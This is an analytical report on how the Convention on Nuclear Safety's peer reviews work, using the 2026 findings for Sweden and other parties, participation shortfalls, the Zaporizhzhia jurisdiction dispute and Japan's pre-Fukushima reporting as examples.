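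Because findings require consensus, a delegation can block one it dislikes, although it has to do so in front of the countries that support it. A sentence in the IAEA's 2023 guidelines offered some protection against bland results by calling for a balanced summary of the views expressed, including disagreements and areas of concern. The 2025 revision dropped it. Rapporteurs should still mention disagreements when they present the findings to all the parties at the final plenary session, where the country under review can reply. But a group that argued over whether a regulator was independent enough could now agree on a written report that doesn't mention the argument.

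### Choosing between the four findings

The group can record four kinds of finding:

- A Challenge is a difficult issue for the country, possibly a demanding task beyond its day-to-day work, or a weakness that it needs to remedy.
- A Suggestion is an action needed to improve how the country carries out its obligations under the Convention.
- A Good Practice is a new or revised practice, policy or programme that contributes significantly to safety. At least one party must have tried and proven it, few others may have adopted it, and countries with similar programmes must be able to use it.
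- An Area of Good Performance is a significant accomplishment for that country, even if others have done the same.

In principle, a Suggestion is a sharper criticism than a Challenge, because it concerns the country's treaty obligations. A Challenge may be a difficulty that is nobody's fault. For example, France's regulator, ASNR, reports that one of the two "key issues" reviewers identified for France was having to examine several applications to build reactors at the same time.

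Country Groups do not distinguish very carefully between Challenges and Suggestions. Switzerland's only Challenge in 2026 was "to establish an overarching national competence strategy", which is an action and so sounds like a Suggestion. Sweden's only Suggestion was to "continue pursuing further development" of its system of technical support organisations, the bodies that give a regulator expert help. This is milder than either of Sweden's Challenges. It also has no end point, so reviewers in 2029 will struggle to decide whether Sweden has done it.

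According to the guidelines, the country under review has often already identified a Challenge before the group agrees on it. This makes consensus easier and rewards candour, but it also lets a government steer the group towards problems it is comfortable discussing. A regulator may want a particular Challenge, since a finding by foreign peers can help it press its ministers for money or a decision.

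A Country Group decides what to praise mainly by whether it is new. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report* proposed several Good Practices. According to the British regulator, ONR (2026), reviewers recognised one of them, a trial "regulatory sandbox" for artificial intelligence (a controlled setting for trying out new technology with regulators involved), as a Good Practice. They classed another, the removal of fuel from closed reactors, as an Area of Good Performance. The proposal on preparing to transfer licences and ownership is not among the nine items of praise that ONR lists.

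### Sweden in 2026

Sweden had six reactors in operation and seven shut down, and its government wanted new plants with the capacity of ten large reactors by 2045. Its Country Group had 14 members, 12 of which attended the Review Meeting. Russia, Hungary and the Netherlands are the only other members that run nuclear plants.

Sweden had two Challenges from the previous review. The first was to build up expertise at the regulator and the licence holders, to prepare for new plants and respond to an IAEA peer review mission. The regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), grew from 315 employees at the end of 2023 to 394 at the end of 2025. It also expanded its operations in Gothenburg to recruit from a wider area, and reported that it had met its recruitment goals.

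The group closed this Challenge only "with respect to regulatory competences". On licence holders, Sweden had answered that applications for new reactors would probably come from a newly established company, not from existing operators. Even if so, that company would need experienced staff. To address this gap, the group opened a new, wider Challenge for the government to adopt a national strategy on expertise across the nuclear sector. SSM had proposed such a strategy in 2022, following recommendations from peer review missions in 2012 and 2022. The executive summary omits the qualification about regulatory competences and counts both earlier Challenges as closed.

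The second earlier Challenge was to adapt Swedish rules and licensing to new reactors. SSM had reviewed its regulations, made minor updates in March 2026 and issued a guide for applicants. The government had sent proposed changes to the law to parliament on 10 March, a month before the Review Meeting. The group closed this Challenge before parliament had acted on them.

Belgium's group seems to have been stricter. Belgium had a Challenge to secure money for its regulator, FANC, after most of the country's reactors close. A law allowed the state to give FANC grants, but nobody had settled the practical arrangements, and the group left the Challenge open. The cases differ because Sweden had finished more of the work. Even so, "closed" can mean that a country has solved a problem, that it has made enough progress, or that the group has restated what remains as a new finding.

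Sweden's other new Challenge was to balance SSM's resources between licensing new plants and supervising existing ones, when nobody knows how many projects will go ahead or when. The group also recorded four Areas of Good Performance:

- regulating radiation protection, nuclear safety and security together;
- mobile equipment that maps fallout from vehicles and sends the data in real time;
- strengthening the containments of boiling water reactors against steam explosions in a severe accident;
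- the organisational changes that allowed SSM to grow so much in two years.

SSM's growth helped to close one Challenge and earned praise, while the use of its staff became a new Challenge. These findings are consistent because a regulator can recruit well and still have too few inspectors if several companies apply for licences at once. The new Challenge would be more useful if it included how many of the 394 employees supervise existing reactors, so that the next reviewers had a starting point.

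### Compliance without a verdict on safety

The group formally concluded that Sweden had complied with three articles of the Convention. Sweden submitted its National Report on time and "therefore complies with Article 5", attended the meeting as Article 24 requires, and satisfied Article 20 by giving a presentation and answering questions. The reports on Belgium and Switzerland use almost identical wording.

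These conclusions are easy to verify but cover very little. The reasoning on Article 5 is also incomplete, because the article requires a report to cover every obligation, and a report can arrive on time without doing so.

A Country Group comments separately on the quality of a national report. Sweden's group observed that the content and structure of the country's report complied with the guidance. Belgium's group reached the same conclusion about Belgium's report, though it noted that the report gave no further information on carrying out the Vienna Declaration, the political commitment of 2015. The IAEA's reporting guidelines only make suggestions, so it is hard to see how a report could fail to comply. The remark is best taken to mean that the report was in the expected format and covered the expected subjects.

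The group listed inspections, upgrades and the results of peer review missions, but it did not say whether Sweden's six operating reactors are safe enough or whether Sweden meets the safety obligations in Articles 6 to 19. It observed only that the Swedish report "addresses compliance" with the principles of the Vienna Declaration. The review guidelines describe the groups' work as "a basis for assessing safety", which leaves the assessment itself to others.

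This restraint is sensible because the parties have no common technical standard, the group has not inspected anything, and Sweden would have had to agree to any verdict on its own plants. Twelve delegations with a few hours for each country could not responsibly certify a reactor. But governments can easily make the findings sound like a certificate. In ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), the Swiss regulator's director general, Marc Kenzelmann, said the findings showed that Switzerland "continues to have a high level of safety" in international comparisons. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's report on Switzerland contains neither that verdict nor any comparison with other countries. Swiss plants may well deserve the description, but the evidence would have to come from another source.

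### The totals for 2026

The seven groups recorded 450 findings in April 2026, according to the IAEA's summary of the meeting. Of these findings, 229 were items of praise and 221 were Challenges and Suggestions. The averages below are based on the 79 parties that gave presentations.

| Finding | Total | Average per party | Sweden | Switzerland | Belgium | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
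| Good Practice | 22 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Area of Good Performance | 207 | 2.6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Challenge | 164 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Not stated |
| Suggestion | 57 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not stated | Not stated |

The French and British figures come from the regulators' announcements. France's two Challenges are the "key issues" ASNR mentions, and ONR's announcement covers only praise. Belgium's figure leaves out the Challenge that stayed open, which its report lists among the Challenges in the executive summary but not among the new findings. It is unclear from the IAEA's summary whether the total of 164 includes such cases.

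Good Practices were distributed very unevenly, which the averages don't show. Britain received five of the 22 and France one. Even if the other 16 all went to different countries, at least 61 of the 79 parties received none. This is partly by design, since the definition excludes practices that most countries already follow.

Some of the unevenness probably comes from the groups themselves. At the Third Extraordinary Meeting, the parties introduced checklists to help groups identify Good Practices and Areas of Good Performance consistently. During the Review Meeting, the president, vice-presidents and group chairs met to discuss the previous day's sessions, including any Good Practices awarded. The parties still noted "different evaluation methods and outcomes" among the groups, and according to the summary, achieving consistency will take more work.

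Similar work sometimes received different ratings in the published findings. The French nuclear industry's plan for anticipating its staffing needs was a Good Practice, while Britain's delivery of its Nuclear Skills Plan was an Area of Good Performance. British work on the effects of climate change on nuclear sites was a Good Practice, while French work on adapting to climate change was an Area of Good Performance. One plan may have been newer or better tested than the other, but the one-line descriptions do not show this. Switzerland and Britain earned praise for taking part in a European review of fire protection, while Sweden and Belgium took part without receiving an Area of Good Performance for it. This is probably because Sweden and Belgium had to take part as members of the European Union, and the Swiss finding was specifically for voluntary participation.

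Counting findings is a poor way to compare countries, because a country with many Challenges might have a weak regulator, an ambitious building programme, a candid delegation or a demanding Country Group. Readers can learn more by following a single Challenge from one report to the next, provided they check why the group closed it.

### How shared problems reach the next reports

When several countries have the same difficulty, the parties can name it a Major Common Issue. The officers of each group list candidates from the reviews and from proposals made in the discussions. They share the list with the group's members before it goes to the president, and all the parties discuss the issues in the second week. The president then recommends that parties cover the agreed issues in their next National Reports. The parties agreed on eight issues at the 2023 meeting, and those with nuclear plants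 covered them in their 2025 reports under the relevant articles.

The first issue on the 2026 list, on staffing and knowledge transfer, is an example of this. Sweden and Switzerland both received a Challenge to adopt a national strategy on expertise. The meeting's summary combines such concerns into a general account of an ageing workforce, difficulty attracting and keeping qualified staff, and the need to pass knowledge to a new generation. It adds that regulators need stable funding to plan ahead and remain independent, a concern similar to the subject of Belgium's open Challenge. Countries that received no such Challenge should now also describe their situation, where applicable, in the reports due in about August 2028.

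The other four issues on the list are:

- **Extreme weather:** Parties noted the need to account for changing conditions in safety assessments, regulatory decisions and long-term planning, for both existing and new plants.
- **Artificial intelligence:** Many countries are still working out how to regulate its use in nuclear safety work. The concerns include transparency, validation, data quality and how people interact with the systems. Operators should keep the prime responsibility for safety, with competent people overseeing the technology.
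- **Emergencies in extraordinary circumstances:** These include natural disasters and armed conflicts. Parties called for better coordination within countries, monitoring of effects across borders, and clear and timely communication between governments.
- **Supply chains:** Plants may have difficulty finding new suppliers or specialised services, which could affect maintenance, modernisation and long-term operation.

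This procedure makes up for some of what the parties lose by reviewing whole countries instead of subjects, because in 2028 many of them will report on the same five issues. But the president asked them only to describe their "current national situation", so nobody has to set a target or supply a common statistic. Answers on staffing, for example, would be much easier to compare if each party were asked for its number of inspectors and the share due to retire within ten years.

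Under the review guidelines, the public summary should also list significant concerns without naming the parties involved, so a reader can learn, for example, that the workforce is ageing but not which countries have the worst shortages.

### What stays secret

Article 27 of the Convention keeps the debates confidential so that delegates can speak frankly. An official may admit to other regulators that an inspection programme is short of staff, but would hesitate if a newspaper could quote it the next day. About two-thirds of the parties that answered the GAO's survey for its 2010 report opposed letting the public observe the meetings, although most wanted more public access to the results.

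The IAEA's introductory booklet extends this rule to National Reports on the ground that the debates are confidential, but it also encourages governments to publish them. Country Review Reports go to all the parties through the secure website. The Swedish, Swiss and Belgian ones are marked "Restricted", but the regulators of all three countries have put theirs online.

The need for frank discussion is a weaker reason for withholding these reports than for closing the debates. A Country Review Report does not attribute remarks to individual delegates, and the country has already agreed to the text. But governments might argue more over wording if they knew that publication was automatic. The Summary Report is public, and ENSI describes "lengthy and hard-fought debates" over its content in 2026. Much of that debate concerned the war in Ukraine, so it is weak evidence of how governments would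 react to publishing ordinary safety findings. Because publication is voluntary, the available reports probably come disproportionately from countries that are comfortable with the results.

National Reports are easier to obtain. Since the seventh Review Meeting, in 2017, the IAEA has published each report within 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects. Before then, a report became public only if the government chose to publish it. For the 2026 meeting, the 90 days ended on 23 July.

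By the time of the April meeting, only 12 of the 85 reports submitted were on the IAEA's public website: those of Argentina, Belarus, Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Latvia, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Some other countries had put theirs on national websites. When a country waits until after the meeting to publish, journalists and independent experts cannot use its report to suggest questions during the review.

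The GAO's figures show how publication worked when it depended on each government's initiative.

| Review Meeting | Parties due to report | Reports on the IAEA's public website | Sets of answers on the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 46 | 23 | 3 |
| 2002 | 53 | 28 | 11 |
| 2005 | 55 | 30 | 6 |
| 2008 | 60 | 28 (26 in the GAO's text) | 5 |

The GAO's chart and text give different figures for 2008, but both show a decline after 2005. In the text, the share of parties posting their reports fell from 55 per cent in 2005 to 43 per cent in 2008. Eight countries that posted reports for the 2005 meeting, including Japan, South Korea and Belgium, did not post them for 2008. Estonia, India and Pakistan posted theirs for the first time. These totals are not directly comparable with the 12 reports public in April 2026, because that was before the automatic release.

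The automatic release does not cover the written answers, in which a country may have had to explain a gap in its report. Some governments publish their answers themselves, but the number on the IAEA's website fell by more than half between 2002 and 2008, according to the GAO.

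## Missing reports, late reports and disputed facts

Thirteen of the 98 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety sent no National Report for the April 2026 Review Meeting. They broke one of the treaty's few unqualified duties and faced no penalty. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so they withheld little information about reactors. The Zaporizhzhia plant poses a harder problem because both Ukraine and Russia claim to regulate it.

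### Who fell short

The IAEA's summary of the 2026 meeting lists every party that missed a step in the review process. The table compares the 2026 counts with those in the IAEA's summary of the 2023 meeting and in *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (2017) by Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian regulator who presided over the 2017 meeting.

| Shortfall | 2017 (80 parties) | 2023 (91 parties) | 2026 (98 parties) | Parties with nuclear plants among them in 2026 |
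|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 (1%) | 8 (9%) | 13 (13%) | None |
| Late report | 21 (26%) | 9 (10%) | 11 (11%) | China |
| No written questions | 21 (26%) | 30 (33%) | 33 (34%) | Mexico, and Kazakhstan, whose only plant is closed |
| Did not attend | 3 (4%) | 10 (11%) | 11 (11%) | None |
| Attended but gave no presentation | 3 (4%) | 3 (3%) | 8 (8%) | None |

The 2023 column covers only the ninth review cycle. All but four parties also submitted reports for the eighth cycle, whose meeting the pandemic prevented. The last row is harder to compare across years than the others. Its 2017 and 2023 figures count parties that missed their Country Group sessions, while the 2026 figure may include parties that attended without presenting.

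Missing reports have become more common, and new members explain only part of the increase. Six of the 13 parties that sent no report in 2026 were not among the 80 counted in 2017. Among those 80, the number that sent no report rose from one in 2017 to seven in 2026.

The share of parties that reported on time has not declined in the same way. It was 73 per cent in 2017, 81 per cent in 2023 and 76 per cent in 2026. But parties that missed the deadline were less likely to report at all in 2026 than in 2017. In 2017, 21 of the 22 late parties eventually sent a report, compared with 11 of 24 in 2026.

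A late report can be a sign that a party will miss the next one. Of the nine parties that were late in 2023, five (Lebanon, Madagascar, Mali, Moldova and Myanmar) submitted no report in 2026. Morocco submitted no report in 2023 but submitted one on time in 2026. Libya has missed every reporting cycle since 2017, although it sent delegates to all three meetings.

### Why it matters who has reactors

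Nine parties took no part in the 2026 review. They sent no report, asked no questions and did not attend the meeting in Vienna. When a party without nuclear power plants does this, such as Benin or Bolivia, other governments miss some information about its emergency plans and radiation protection, but none about the condition of a plant.

China's late report matters more because China has one of the world's largest nuclear programmes. Every week of delay cuts into the 15 weeks reviewers have to read reports and write questions. The IAEA's summary doesn't give the date China's report arrived, so it is hard to judge how much the delay hurt the review.

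Uzbekistan, which plans to build its first nuclear plant, joined the Convention after the cycle had begun. A country that joins mid-cycle must report 90 days before the meeting, which is already after the normal deadline for questions. Uzbekistan submitted its report on 2 March, seven weeks late and six weeks before the meeting opened.

Bangladesh deserves more attention than these figures suggest, because reviewers can be most useful to a country before its reactors have a long operating history. It was building its first plant in 2023, when it missed its own Country Group session. In 2026 it reported on time and gave a presentation, but it did not respond to its written questions, and reviewers can't do much without answers. The only other two parties that did not respond, Lebanon and Tunisia, have no plants.

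Mexico, which runs a nuclear plant, asked no questions in 2026. It had asked some in 2023, so this may be a one-time lapse. But Jammal recorded that in 2017 a diplomat from Mexico's mission in Vienna gave the country's presentation without enough technical support, so the group had no operator or regulator to question.

### Encouragement without penalties

The other parties have few ways to respond. They can name the absentees in the summary report, as they did in 2026, and urge them to do better. Even the 2026 report was gently worded. It described a "relatively high number" of parties as having "only partially met" their obligations in the review, though nine of them had met none. It "highly encouraged" all parties to take part and asked the IAEA secretariat to continue its training activities.

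The parties also asked the secretariat to consider incomplete participation when it plans the next timetable, because empty slots disrupt a crowded week. This is sensible administration, but it accommodates the breach. A party that fails to report keeps its vote, its seat and its right to question others.

Training makes sense if a government wants to report and lacks the people to do it. Before the 2017 meeting, Jammal asked a vice-president from Ghana, Geoffrey Emi-Reynolds, to lead a session on why countries without plants took so little part. The participants identified several causes:

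- governments gave the work little support because other needs competed for the money;
- some did not understand what the review required of them;
- some had no law establishing an independent regulator;
- qualified staff were scarce, which made it hard both to write a report and to comment on anyone else's.

A course in Vienna can help with the second and fourth problems, but it is unlikely to persuade a finance ministry, and only a country's own legislature can pass a nuclear law.

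Direct diplomacy may also help, because it is aimed at the governments that decide whether to assign anyone to write the report. Jammal's slides for a meeting of regulators describe a campaign of meetings, letters and formal diplomatic approaches to raise participation in 2017. That year 79 of the 80 parties submitted reports, the best result to that point. One good year does not prove that the campaign worked, especially as more than a quarter of the reports were late.

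A penalty could easily make matters worse, because a country with no reactors gains little from the Convention and is free to leave. The case for penalties is stronger when a country with operating plants refuses to report, but there was no such case at the 2023 and 2026 meetings, so the lack of sanctions has not yet been tested in the most serious situation.

### Two regulators for one plant

In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Its six reactors have produced no electricity since September 2022. In October 2022, Russia claimed to have annexed the surrounding region, and the UN General Assembly declared the attempted annexation invalid. According to its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), the IAEA complies with that resolution and treats the plant as Ukrainian. In a note that the IAEA circulated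 in July 2025, Russia called this a distortion.

The two governments now describe different legal systems for the same reactors.

| Subject | Ukraine's position | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The plant is Ukrainian | The plant passed to Russia in 2022 |
| Regulator | State Nuclear Regulatory Inspectorate of Ukraine | Rostekhnadzor |
| Operator | Energoatom | A Russian company set up in October 2022 |
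| Unit 1 | Must stay in cold shutdown | Licensed to operate until 2035 |

Russia's licence for Unit 1 dates from 23 December 2025. Atom Media's *Zaporozhskaya Nuclear Power Plant Receives Rostechnadzor License to Operate Unit 1* (2025), a press release from the Russian nuclear industry, describes the equipment checks and repairs that preceded it. The head of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, spoke of a possible return to generating electricity, which would need a separate decision. Russia planned to license the other five units by the end of 2027. In the meantime it relied on old licences from the Ukrainian regulator, which it had shut out, and had decreed that these could remain in force until January 2028.

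Ukraine told the other parties at the 2023 review meeting that the war prevented it from meeting all its obligations. Its report for the meeting was late and dealt mainly with the war's effects on its plants. Chornobyl NPP's *Joint Review Meeting to the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) describes a review of Articles 9, 10 and 16, which cover the licence holder's responsibility, the priority of safety and emergency preparedness. Ukraine could not fully carry out two of the three. According to the same account, Russia's delegates tried to justify their country's actions and, in the process, confirmed that Russian troops were at a Ukrainian plant. Chornobyl NPP is a Ukrainian state enterprise, so this is one side's version of the exchange.

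For the 2026 meeting, Russia went further and covered Zaporizhzhia in its own National Report, claiming that the plant was now under Russian jurisdiction. The UK had already objected to the same tactic in March 2025 under the sister treaty on spent fuel and waste. ONR's *Statement on behalf of the UK delegation to the Eighth Review Meeting* (2025) asked the parties to reject Russia's reporting on Ukrainian facilities.

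### How the other parties responded

Many parties took Ukraine's side in both years. The *EURATOM Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), listed nine articles of the convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from carrying out. The 2026 Euratom statement added a tenth, Article 8, on the regulatory body, and condemned Russia's claim to jurisdiction. Twenty-six EU states issued it with Euratom, and 11 other countries, including Canada, Japan and Ukraine, aligned themselves with it. Hungary had joined the 2023 statement but did not join the 2026 one.

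The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) made the legal argument most directly. It held that under Article 4 only Ukraine may report on Zaporizhzhia, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. Article 4 requires each party to carry out its obligations through its own national law, but does not mention competing claims to a plant. The definition of a nuclear installation in Article 2 is more relevant because it covers plants under a party's "jurisdiction". However, Russia and Ukraine dispute who has jurisdiction over Zaporizhzhia, and the treaty gives nobody the power to decide.

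The parties adopt their summary report by consensus, so neither Ukraine nor Russia could be outvoted on its wording. As a result, the 2023 report said that an unnamed party could "only partially fulfil" its commitments because of armed conflict in the country. In EEAS's *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), forty-one parties, including the United States, regretted that the summary did not accurately reflect their discussion of Zaporizhzhia. Every Country Group had discussed the consequences of Russia's invasion for nuclear safety.

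The 2026 sentence is more specific, attributing the unnamed party's difficulty to "the loss of control of one of its nuclear installations". A footnote adds that some parties made "disagreeing statements on the reporting on ZNPP", an abbreviation the summary never spells out, and refers readers to the separate President's Report for those statements. This time Euratom and its partners welcomed the mention, although Britain had wanted the meeting to reject Russia's reporting and it had not done so.

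There is a reasonable case for this compromise, since a fight over one paragraph could have left the other parties without an agreed record of two weeks' work. Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, urged delegates to take geopolitical disputes to other forums and protect the technical review. However, removing the politics from the summary also left out much of the safety problem, because who regulates a plant is itself a technical question. If two authorities give staff conflicting orders, the staff cannot operate the plant safely until they know which to follow.

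### What a report cannot settle

The common format for National Reports depends on each plant having one regulator and one licence holder whose accounts reviewers can compare. At Zaporizhzhia, most of the parties that have commented recognise only Ukraine's right to report, but Ukraine's inspectors cannot enter the site. UNN's *Ukraine does not have complete information about the situation* reports that Ukraine has limited access to information and that preparations for the long-term operation of Units 1, 2 and 6, including safety re-evaluations, have stopped. Russia has access to the site and has licensed Unit 1 for ten more years.

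A foreign reviewer cannot resolve this dispute by reading both reports carefully. Ukraine can describe its law accurately but may not know the current condition of a pump. Russia can report that condition, but it is an occupying power and wants the licence accepted. Even asking Russia a written question about Unit 1 could look like accepting its right to answer.

Independent observers help more. IAEA experts stationed at the plant have reported that Ukrainian operators were exhausted and that there were military vehicles in the turbine halls of Units 1 and 2, which added to the risk of fire. The agency also negotiates with those in control of the site. Atom Media's *Interagency consultations between Russia and the IAEA on Zaporozhskaya NPP* (2026) describes a 13th round of talks in July 2026, with the head of Rostekhnadzor in the Russian delegation. Such talks let the IAEA gather facts from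 Russia while still treating the plant as Ukrainian.

The reporting guidelines could make a similar distinction by suggesting that a party list any plant its regulator cannot enter, give the date of the last inspection and identify the source of any later information. This would keep readers from mistaking old information for current information, though it would not settle who owns Zaporizhzhia.

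### Reactors outside the Convention

Iran is still the only IAEA member that generates nuclear power without being a party to the Convention. Its Bushehr plant began supplying electricity in 2011. Iran has not signed the treaty. Algeria, Israel, Monaco, Nicaragua, the Philippines and Sudan have signed but not ratified it, and none of them generates nuclear power.

The IAEA's members regularly encourage countries with nuclear plants, or plans for them, to join the convention. Egypt was already building its first plant when the parties met in March 2023, but it had signed the convention without ratifying it. It had become a party by the 2026 meeting. But nobody can require Iran to join. The IAEA's General Conference acknowledged in *Nuclear and radiation safety* (2024) that joining such treaties is a sovereign decision.

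Iran therefore breaks no duty under the Convention by not reporting, but Benin does. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, which are across the Gulf from Iran's Bushehr reactor, are all parties and all reported late in 2026. They must plan for an accident at the reactor if it could affect them, but the Convention gives them no right to question Iran about it.

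## Fukushima and the revision of the guidelines

Before the Fukushima Daiichi plant failed, Japan had submitted all four of the National Reports it owed and had sent the other parties its fifth, which they were due to discuss in Vienna in April 2011. On 11 March an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators. The cores of three reactors melted. Investigators later criticised the independence of Japan's regulator, its treatment of natural hazards and its rules on severe accidents, all of which the reporting guidelines already covered.

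### What Japan reported in 2010

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's regulator at the time, prepared the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010). NISA checked the whole text against the third revision of the reporting guidelines instead of just updating its previous report. The parties adopted that revision in September 2009, before the Fukushima accident, but the IAEA published it on 4 April 2011, so it is easy to mistake for a response to the accident.

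The report acknowledged that the regulator, NISA, was formally part of the energy agency within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was in charge of using nuclear power as an energy source. The Government of Japan argued that regulation was still effectively separate from the use of nuclear power, because the minister delegated regulatory work to NISA, the energy agency took no part in NISA's decisions, and a separate Nuclear Safety Commission supervised and audited NISA. But the report also said that NISA took some of its proposed decisions to the minister.

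One passage shows how easily the two roles could mix. According to the chapter on existing plants, Japan's nuclear industry needed to maintain its skills by "capturing overseas markets" until it began replacing old reactors in about 2030. Exports are an odd concern for a regulator's safety report, though a government may reasonably want them. The energy agency and the Federation of Electric Power Companies had both helped to prepare the report.

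The report was much less open about outside advice. An IAEA peer review mission had examined NISA in June 2007. The report lists three main findings: Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, NISA played a major role in developing it, and work was under way to improve relations with industry and others. It mentions that the team made recommendations and suggestions but lists none of them and refers readers to the ministry's website. One recommendation was to clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, especially in writing safety guides.

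The same report had room for a full-page table of the results of another IAEA mission, to a single reactor at Mihama, which included praise for the safety devices on the plant's ladders. The guidelines encouraged parties to report the results of such missions, "including recommendations and follow-up actions". Japan had planned to invite the 2007 team back in February 2010 but postponed the visit, saying it would be more useful once NISA had carried out the advice of a domestic committee. The visit had still not taken place when the Fukushima accident happened.

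The report covers natural hazards in detail, but mainly earthquakes. In July 2007 an earthquake struck near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant with seven reactors owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned Fukushima Daiichi. The ground acceleration at Unit 1 reached 680 gal (centimetres per second squared), about two and a half times the 273 gal that the designers had assumed in that direction. Water spilled from the spent fuel pools of all seven units. A deformed doorway kept staff out of the emergency response room, so they had to set up a temporary headquarters. TEPCO found 3,600 deviations from the required condition of the plant and considered 85 of them important for safety.

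Six months before Fukushima, Japan had therefore told other parties that a natural event could far exceed design assumptions and affect every reactor on a site at once. NISA had ordered companies to re-evaluate their plants under a seismic guide revised in September 2006, and after the 2007 earthquake it told them to take that earthquake into account. By March 2010 NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission had finished reviewing results, some of them interim, for 11 installations. The report's account of this re-evaluation, under Article 6, does not mention tsunamis.

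### What the other parties had pressed Japan to do

The report also shows what concerned Japan's reviewers at the previous meeting, in 2008, because it answers the seven Challenges they recorded:

- act on the advice of the 2007 mission and prepare for its return;
- re-evaluate the seismic safety of existing plants;
- assess the safety of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa;
- finish improving the inspection system;
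- improve periodic safety reviews, taking into account the possibility of "back-fitting";
- make more use of risk estimates in regulation;
- reduce the total radiation dose to workers.

The most important item on this list was back-fitting, which means upgrading existing plants to meet newer requirements. NISA replied that Japan's periodic safety reviews covered how companies ran their plants but not how the plants were designed. It said back-fitting had "not been institutionalized" because the plants had been built with more safety margin than the design criteria required. It also said it carried out a safety assessment whenever new knowledge about design emerged.

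The answer was candid, and it should have worried anyone who also read the pages on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where the design assumptions had just proved badly wrong. But reviewers had little time to follow it up. Although they could send written questions in the winter of 2010–11, they could not discuss the answer with Japan as a group until after the accident.

None of the seven Challenges concerned NISA's position inside the ministry or mentioned tsunamis. Regulatory independence had been an issue for the parties in general in 2008. In its summary, Japan addressed this and eight other subjects in a single sentence, saying that it had acted or was acting on them and that details were in the relevant chapters.

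### What the investigators found

The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. According to the commission, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of electricity at Fukushima Daiichi.

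The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident was less accusatory but overlapped with these findings. It described a widespread assumption in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. It found that responsibility for regulation was divided, so it was not fully clear who could issue binding safety instructions. It also found that Japanese practice differed from international practice on periodic safety reviews, hazard re-evaluation and severe accident management. The Japanese government's own investigation addressed similar issues in a chapter called *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, which deals with scientific findings about tsunamis, the regulation of severe accidents and the organisations involved in regulation.

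The 2010 report could not have included TEPCO's 2008 calculation that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres at the site, because TEPCO did not give NISA that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. If companies do not fully inform a regulator, its National Report will be incomplete even if the regulator writes it in good faith. This does not excuse NISA entirely, since the parliamentary commission found that regulators had known of the general danger for years.

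### Guidelines, report or reviewers

The table compares the guidelines in force before the accident with what Japan reported and what its reviewers had asked it to do.

| Subject | Guidelines before the accident | Japan's 2010 report | Challenge from 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's independence | Describe how the regulator is separated from agencies that promote nuclear energy | Described NISA's place in the ministry and argued that the separation was effective | None specifically |
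| Peer review missions | Report results, including recommendations | Gave three general findings and no individual recommendations on NISA | Act on the advice and prepare for a follow-up |
| Natural hazards | Cover protection against external flooding and earthquakes, and any re-evaluation of the site | Gave a long account of earthquakes, without mentioning tsunamis in the Article 6 account of re-evaluation | Seismic re-evaluation |
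| Severe accidents | Cover design changes, back-fitting and procedures | Stated that back-fitting was not institutionalised | Improve periodic reviews, considering back-fitting |

The guidelines deserve the least blame. Even the original version, which the IAEA published in October 1998, suggested that countries describe the regulator's relationship with bodies that promote nuclear energy and their measures for managing accidents. The third revision did omit accidents at several reactors at once and one natural disaster causing another. But NISA described the effects of the 2007 earthquake on all seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa without being prompted, so an omission did not stop a country from reporting something it considered important.

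Japan's report left out the IAEA mission's recommendations, even though the guidelines encouraged parties to include them and readers needed them to judge the claim that NISA was effectively separate.

The reviewers did fairly well with the material they had. They could have pressed Japan harder on NISA's position, which was plain from the organisation chart, but delegates who had only read a report could hardly have been expected to do better than the IAEA's mission. The mission had interviewed NISA's staff and watched an inspection, and it judged the agency effectively independent and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

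The exchange on back-fitting is the more troubling part of the record because nobody concealed anything. The guidelines covered the subject, the reviewers raised it, and Japan answered honestly that it had no back-fitting system. No change followed, because the Convention gives the other parties no way to require one. Better reporting alone would not have produced a higher sea wall or better-protected generators by March 2011, and a Japanese decision in 2008 to require upgrades might not have done so either.

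### The extraordinary meeting of 2012

At the April 2011 Review Meeting, the parties agreed to hold a special meeting on the accident in 2012. It took place in Vienna from 27 to 31 August, when the Convention had 75 parties. According to PreventionWeb's *IAEA chief urges states' vigorous action in implementing nuclear safety action plan* (2012), about 700 people attended this meeting and the Organisational Meeting held that week.

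For this meeting, each party wrote a short report arranged by topic rather than by treaty article. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Second Extraordinary Meeting* (2012) began with external events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, and had separate parts on what the operators and the regulator had done, including a part on the regulator's work before the accident. In effect, the parties tried the subject-by-subject comparison they had rejected for ordinary reviews in 1999. It was practical this time because the subject was narrow and the reports were short.

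World Nuclear News' *Fukushima lessons discussed* (2012) reported that the findings could lead to amendments to the Convention itself. In 2015, the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration instead of the Swiss amendment. The guidelines were easier to change, and the parties agreed on a first set of revisions at the 2012 meeting. The IAEA published them the following April as the fourth revision.

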